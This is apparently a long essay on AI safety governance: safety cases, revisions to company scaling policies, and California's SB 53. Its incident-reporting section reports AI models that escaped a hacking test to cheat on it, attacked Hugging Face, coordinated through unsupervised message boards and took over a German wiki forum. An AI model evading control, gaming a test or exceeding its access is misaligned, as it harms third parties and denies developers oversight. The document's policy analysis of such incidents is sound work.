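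They make a similar complaint about Anthropic's aim of showing that its models would not "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine our safety measures or cause large-scale catastrophe". Without definitions of "catastrophe" and "undermine", and a number for how unlikely each has to be, no evidence could clearly fail to meet the standard. Clymer and colleagues did define a catastrophe, as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

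The British template avoids the reversal by not setting the acceptable level of risk itself. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody else has already set it after weighing the model's benefits. They express the limit in words because they think a number would suggest more rigor than anyone can currently deliver. This is honest, and it keeps the researchers within the role that Starr had in mind for them. But if no government decides how much risk is acceptable, the company will make that decision.

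Bloomfield and Rushby help explain why numbers are so hard to get. Engineers begin by describing a system's surroundings and listing its hazards, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do either because it doesn't know all the model's uses. Researchers also don't understand in detail how a trained model works, so they can't make up for limited testing with knowledge of the design, as the autopilot's engineers do. That leaves testing from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think delivers "very low confidence". They add that achieving the reliability of a critical system takes different methods, not just more effort with ordinary ones.

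They don't conclude that the attempt is hopeless. Nuclear engineers can't foresee every flood either, so they design for the largest tsunami they consider credible, and AI developers could choose worst cases in the same way. Developers could also work through a few typical uses of a model in full detail, and add a guard, a simpler and well-understood program that checks what the model is about to do and blocks anything outside safe limits. A guard makes sense for a model that controls a chemical plant, where engineers know which pressures are dangerous, but it would help less with a chatbot that advises a hacker, because nobody can define dangerous advice so exactly.

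In late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported finding no hazard analysis or safety requirements in company and national frameworks. The frameworks relied on methods such as red teaming to find problems and further training to fix them, which reminded the two engineers of "the fox guarding the henhouse". Companies have since revised their frameworks.

### Doubts among AI researchers

Some AI researchers are sceptical of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgment because they have to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He also expects that, if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies will be unable to make convincing cases and will carry on regardless. He would rather companies collected evidence about risks,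 including evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. But Greenblatt is describing what people will do under pressure, and the Nimrod aircraft's safety case supports his view. It was also supposed to gather evidence, but the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe.

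Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers. They propose writing doubts into the case as "defeaters", claims that some part of the argument is wrong. Before the case is complete, its authors have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest commissioning a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. This should work better than asking authors to be open-minded, provided that somebody can refuse to sign the case while a serious doubt is unanswered. Goemans and colleagues list doubts without resolving them, which is acceptable in a template but not in a finished safety case.

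Clymer has since moved closer to Greenblatt's position. He now considers risk reports a better near-term aim than safety cases, which take more work and would restrict development more. In a risk report, a company describes the risks it has observed but does not have to show that they are acceptable. Anthropic already publishes such reports.

Nobody has much empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in the older industries, although practitioners there mostly believe they do. This somewhat weakens the engineers' argument from experience, but it doesn't support the AI version, which has even less of a record.

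### What British MPs asked for

British MPs also raised the missing threshold and the missing checks. In September 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. One of its proposed questions, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. At the hearing on 13 October, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees say they had left over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to the companies.

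*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The MPs also found that companies don't have to provide evidence of safety before a release, that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and that the government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. They wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

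Regulations from 1992 require offshore oil operators in Britain to have a safety case, and they already impose most of what the MPs found lacking for frontier AI. Britain has no comparable law for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee the institute access to a model before its release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. The committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and Starr would have agreed.

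Parliament might be disappointed if it relied on independent verification alone, because the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. The MPs seem aware of this, since they also say that the government can't manage AI safety without people who have the right skills. A reviewer of a safety case about an AI system's hacking ability would need to know why the practice tasks were the right ones, which is harder than confirming that a company ran them.

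So far these are recommendations. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered MPs' questions about AI on 30 November, he described the day as the start of a new conversation. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says that the committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. Liam Byrne chairs the committee, so he has an interest in saying so. EU law already requires companies to justify why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable.

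### Scoring the safety case

The marks below are based on the assumption that a safety case is meant for deciding whether a system may start operating and whether it may continue. The first column compares the AI templates with engineering practice, and each later column is compared with the one to its left. The last column describes proposals.

| Feature | AI templates, 2024 | Company frameworks, early 2025 | Commons committee, 2026 |
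|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | weakened: mainly a finished model, with little about its development | kept: dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | strengthened: would also cover training and use inside the company |
| Who examines it | weakened: outside review is one possible piece of evidence | unclear: depends on whom the company invites | strengthened: independent verification |
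| What counts as good enough | weakened: a limit in words, which someone else has to supply | weakened: the company supplies it | strengthened: the government would define acceptable risk |
| What follows from a bad result | weakened: the company follows its own emergency protocol | kept: the company decides | strengthened: the government could halt a deployment |
| What outsiders can see | unclear: the template is public, but a completed case might not be | unclear: a framework can promise a safety case without promising to publish it | strengthened: companies would have to report incidents |

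Goemans and colleagues could fairly object to the first "weakened", since they chose to write about deployment and said so. Changing it to "kept" would barely change the verdict on the companies' version, which would still have no limit on risk set from outside and no one outside the company who could refuse permission.

The Nimrod's safety case shows that scores like these can mislead. On paper, it covered the whole aircraft, had an independent adviser, followed the ministry's standards on tolerable risk, and went to a customer that could have grounded the fleet. It would have scored well on at least four of the five features. A careful reader would first have suspected trouble from the number of hazards still marked as open.

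## Company scaling policies: from a promise to pause to a duty to report

Where no law requires an AI company to hold back a dangerous model, only the company's own safety framework can require it to. The first frameworks relied on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability before stated safeguards are in place, the company pauses until they are. A company can make this promise years before the danger exists. People who disagree about when or whether the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

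### The promise in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, drawing on METR's work. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" to mean harm such as thousands of deaths directly caused by a model.

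A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The threshold for self-copying was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic had to secure such a model against theft by criminals before training it. Before its release, experts had to attack it and find no risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

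The comparison with biosafety was imperfect. Laboratories know which viruses need the strictest precautions, but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic left that level undefined and promised to define tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic also wrote its own levels, whereas laboratories get theirs from the government.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the 2023 policy that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so.

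### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul summit

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

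Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. It described "critical capability levels" and tests meant to give warning before a model reached one. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. This gave managers more discretion than OpenAI's wording did, because they could respond to a warning with another test.

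Later that month, 16 companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below them. An idea from one company's policy was now an international pledge, although a voluntary one. The pledge made no exception for what competitors might do. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could avoid having to stop by setting them high or leaving them vague.

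The companies themselves wrote exceptions into their frameworks that depended on what competitors did. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, from October 2024, went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would have to acknowledge this publicly.

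By mid-2025, then, none of the three had an unconditional commitment to stop. Few readers would have known this from Anthropic's summary of its own policy, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0, clause by clause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 in July.

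| Subject | 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0 | Changes by version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards aren't ready | It must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | It "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
| Competitors' risks | No excuse at first, then a possible reason to lower safeguards | A possible reason to go ahead, if the board and an outside trust approve | None |
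| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required at higher levels, which Anthropic never fully defined | Largely recommendations for the industry; Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections | None |
| Public reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals | Anthropic must disclose that it has made a redaction |
| Outside review | Input from outside experts | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model | The trust can also request a review, and approves the reviewers |
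| Staff access to full risk reports | No such reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees; the others get a lightly redacted version |

The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. In Røvik's terms, the rewrite made a large omission and several additions, so a reader who only counted clauses might well conclude that the policy had become stricter.

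The table leaves out a change to the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic did publish its promised report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

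The higher threshold has been hard to define. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected to automated research. Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace steady.

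This definition matters beyond research because it also determines which models count as "highly capable". A model could therefore be very dangerous in other ways and still not require outside review.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes. The company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, and governments began to require them.

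But the thresholds were much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

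Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Its main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international tools for slowing down together.

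These reasons don't all support the same change. Vague thresholds make it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but they don't prevent a company from acting on its own doubts. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection. The impossibility of some safeguards is an odd reason to drop a commitment to pause, since the commitment was meant for cases in which safeguards weren't ready. Competition is a serious reason, but it depends on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

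### Was it a broken promise?

Critics said it was. They recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and some said that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that learning from experience could justify changing the safeguards, but not removing the "then" from an if-then commitment. Defenders replied that a first attempt at a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot, and that the policy was meant to prepare the way for regulation.

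Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but were writing for themselves, had a rather negative view of the new policy at first and became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception for competitors had made the commitment conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. But they also thought Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent.

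I'd put the emphasis slightly differently.

The accusation fits Anthropic's public statements better than it fits the policy's text, which had contained an exception since 2023. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to keep it, so nobody will know whether it would have paused. Because Anthropic could rewrite the promise with its own board's approval, the promise was always closer to a statement of intent than to a binding commitment.

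There had been smaller signs of this. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 standard into effect, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but Anthropic could make the change without any outsider's agreement.

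Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, make a more basic objection, that such frameworks never justified their confidence. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that safety tests rest on assumptions that developers rarely defend. Developers assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are a good substitute for real ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The two researchers want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the developers can't.

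Anthropic's own record partly supports this objection. Its first policy called for a safety margin, so that a model could grow about sixfold in scale after a test without crossing a threshold unnoticed. A year later, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods couldn't confidently predict it. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly, and it replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. MIRI's rule would probably stop most frontier development today, and whether that is a good reason to adopt the rule or to reject it depends on whether one shares MIRI's view of the danger.

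### Can disclosure replace a commitment to stop?

Unlike a commitment to stop, which a company can carry out itself, a report makes a difference only if someone who reads it can act on it. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards would block many attempts but not enough. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to wait to release the model. Under version 3.4, its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve the release if they thought the benefits justified the risk. If their case depended heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the board and the trust would also have to approve it. Anthropic would then explain its decision publicly.

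Customers who disliked the explanation could switch to another company, though that company might explain less. Employees could object, and at least 200 of them would have read the full report. The trust is best placed to act because it has power over the board. Outside reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreement but can't block anything, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments.

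Anthropic compares outside monitoring with bank supervision. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. In the research on American employers, hiring targets also worked where the government enforced them.

The argument for disclosure is that an honest report is better than a commitment nobody expects the company to keep. Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and the company has to explain in them why it went ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. A company may also be more candid about danger if admitting it doesn't automatically stop a product, although nobody has tested this.

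Yet binding conditions can change what a company does. Anthropic says it built better filters because its own rules would otherwise have stopped it from releasing certain models. The new roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure through public goals, but Anthropic sets the goals, can change them and judges whether it has met them. One early goal, to launch ambitious research projects on security, required only that the company start them. A more demanding goal was to have an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' results.

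Disclosure can therefore replace a commitment to stop only if someone who reads the reports is able and willing to order a stop. At Anthropic, that role falls to the board and the trust that elects most of its members.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

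Anthropic delayed training because the safeguards weren't good enough, which is very close to what the 2023 policy promised. But Anthropic itself chose the standard, when to delay and for how long. The current policy allows such a delay but didn't require this one, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest text on 2 December. Outsiders can't use that text to check whether the company has met its new standard, or to insist on another delay if the next model falls short.

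The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down without a rule. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic was continuing its other research, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

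Both figures can be right, because a delay may cost a company a lot and still give the world little extra time. The estimate also doesn't cover whether Anthropic used the six weeks to make the model more secure, which was the main reason it gave for the delay.

Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

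Williams and Freund argued in the spring that a company worried about competition should push harder for regulation, and Amodei now does. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, a power that Anthropic's own policy reserves for its executives, board and trust.

### Scoring the scaling policy

The marks are based on the assumption that a scaling policy is meant to keep a company from building or releasing a model its safeguards can't handle. Anthropic's 2023 policy is the benchmark for both columns.

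| Feature | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | kept: severe risks from frontier models | strengthened: adds sabotage by AI systems and an overall assessment of risk, though nuclear and radiological weapons have dropped out |
| Who examines it | kept: mainly the company | strengthened: the trust can order an outside review |
| What counts as good enough | weakened: each company chooses its own thresholds, with no common minimum | weakened: the company can weigh benefits and competitors' risks against the danger |
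| What follows from a bad result | kept: no development or release, in the extreme | weakened: a delay is compulsory only in two competitive situations |
| What outsiders can see | strengthened: 16 companies agree to publish frameworks | strengthened: regular risk reports, with redactions disclosed |

A reader who never believed that Anthropic would pause could change the 2026 mark for consequences to "kept", which would make the new policy stronger on three of the five features and weaker only on what counts as good enough. A reader who believed the 2023 promise to pause could instead change the mark to "lost", because the two situations in which Anthropic must delay may never arise. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that every close competitor was already acting safely. Neither is likely in the race that Amodei describes, where the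 leading companies are a few months apart.

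## California's SB 53: what changed between the bill and the law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as Anthropic did in February, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

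The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Readers can check the list against the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was California's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor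 would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards.

Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements didn't depend on where a system was used, and he wanted rules based on evidence.

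Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found the group's principles surprisingly close to those of the vetoed bill. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53, which had mainly been a whistleblower protection bill, around these recommendations. He described one big difference from SB 1047 as "no liability."

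### What the legislators changed

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safety document | A safety protocol, needed before training | A "safety and security protocol" | A "frontier AI framework" |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
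| Size of company with full duties | Any developer of a covered model | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could update the law's scope | A state board | The Attorney General | The legislature, with advice from a state department |

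The safety document's new name came with a looser description of its contents. Early official summaries of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), said a company had to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail". The enacted text instead requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. On a literal reading, a company could meet the requirement on assessors by writing that it invites them when it sees fit. The new name is closer to the ones companies had already chosen, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

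The law folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk," probably without losing much. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Companies must still describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

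Two smaller edits to the same definition matter more. The July version required more than 100 victims, and the enacted version is stricter because it lowered that number. But the July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted version counts only harm from a single incident. If an AI agent carried out 1,000 cyberattacks that each did $2 million of damage, a company could argue that no single incident came near the threshold, even though the total damage was $2 billion.

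The new $1 million penalty is small for companies under the full rules. They have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first offence would have been at least about $10 million, since every covered model cost over $100 million to train. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller developers of frontier models must report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

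Legislators removed the audit requirement in an earlier round of amendments than the one that changed the name. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee's staff pointed out that this would leave outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. Together, these cuts mean that a company invites its own outside testers, and a tester who finds something alarming has less protection than an employee.

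Legislators also added requirements. Companies must review their frameworks every year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Earlier versions of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the law keeps the summaries confidential.

### The reasons on each side

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the cuts to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's reference to "opposition concerns" fits that account but doesn't show which objection led to which edit.

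The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They said a company might not have all the facts within 15 days of an incident. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries from the state.

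Their best argument was against the revenue threshold. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and risky model, and they quoted a warning from Newsom's own experts against thresholds based on a company's size. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. The legislature nevertheless raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to the law's text, the aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though their models may need further legislation one day.

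Anthropic supported the bill. It told legislators that the requirements would "formalize practices" it and other companies already followed, and it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also feared that companies would otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. These are good reasons to make disclosure compulsory but weaker reasons to drop the audits. The auditor would have checked only whether a company had substantially complied with its own protocol, so the company would still have been free to choose its technical methods.

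The stronger objections to SB 1047's other provisions were practical. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics considered the full-shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development.

### What the law added to voluntary practice

The legislature acknowledged that its main idea, the frontier AI framework, came from the industry. In one finding, it wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but that not all companies report consistently or in enough detail.

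The law turns three parts of this voluntary practice into duties:

- A large developer must comply with its own framework. Before, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, though there is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- It must not punish or silence certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

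The first duty has a gap because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. It could apparently lower a standard, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards. The law does punish a company that secretly ignores a standard it still claims to follow.

The third duty covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The title *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) goes a little too far, because general California labor law still protects other employees who report a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. Protection is less clear for an ordinary engineer who sees a danger but no violation. If a model began to evade its developer's controls and the company handled this as its framework described, the engineer might have nothing illegal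 to report.

### Which incidents a company has to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contacted the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

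The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that they worked together through message boards without human involvement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats these boards as unauthorized communication and discusses the models' tampering with infrastructure.

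In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum. Later that month, the company disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", and its definition has four categories.

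| Category in the law | Hugging Face | German wiki forum |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No: no reported injuries | No: no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No: the reported harm was far too small | No: the same |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but no reported injuries | No: the same |
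| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test of that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI |

The Hugging Face incident probably meets one of the fourth category's three conditions easily, which is that the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The incident also arguably showed an increased catastrophic risk, since the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack by themselves, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of that risk.

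Deception is the difficult condition, because breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily deceive the person who built it, though using a hidden channel to avoid supervision might. A lawyer could reasonably argue for reporting the incident, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded it did not meet the threshold.

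OpenAI's silence about the German forum doesn't help to classify that incident, because the legal test is whether the model deceived the developer. The six later incidents would need the same analysis. Unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous, each of them must be reported only if it fits the fourth category.

Under the enacted text of SB 53, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Some summaries differ. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that major property damage is enough, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also described "damages" as enough. The confusion may arise because SB 53 defines the term twice. The second definition, in the whistleblower section, includes property damage, but only when it results from unauthorized access to a model's weights, or from their alteration or theft.

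One of the 13 items on the committee's list is that legislators had limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The change has a reasonable purpose, because companies may see many minor failures in tests, and a small state office could not investigate them all. But it also excluded near misses in those categories from the state's reporting system. Many people called these warning shots, and they are often the best warning before a disaster.

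A duty to report might not have made much difference in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The German case is a better argument for a wider definition, since the public didn't hear of it for weeks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act.

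A company can also violate SB 53 without a reportable incident. If OpenAI's framework promised a way of containing models during tests and OpenAI did not follow it, the state could seek a penalty. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). California has many other laws to sue under, so the lawsuit alone doesn't show that SB 53 applied.

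### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait for proof. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know the most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

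The study supports this approach but finds important parts unfinished. California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still face basic choices about how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, co-led Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

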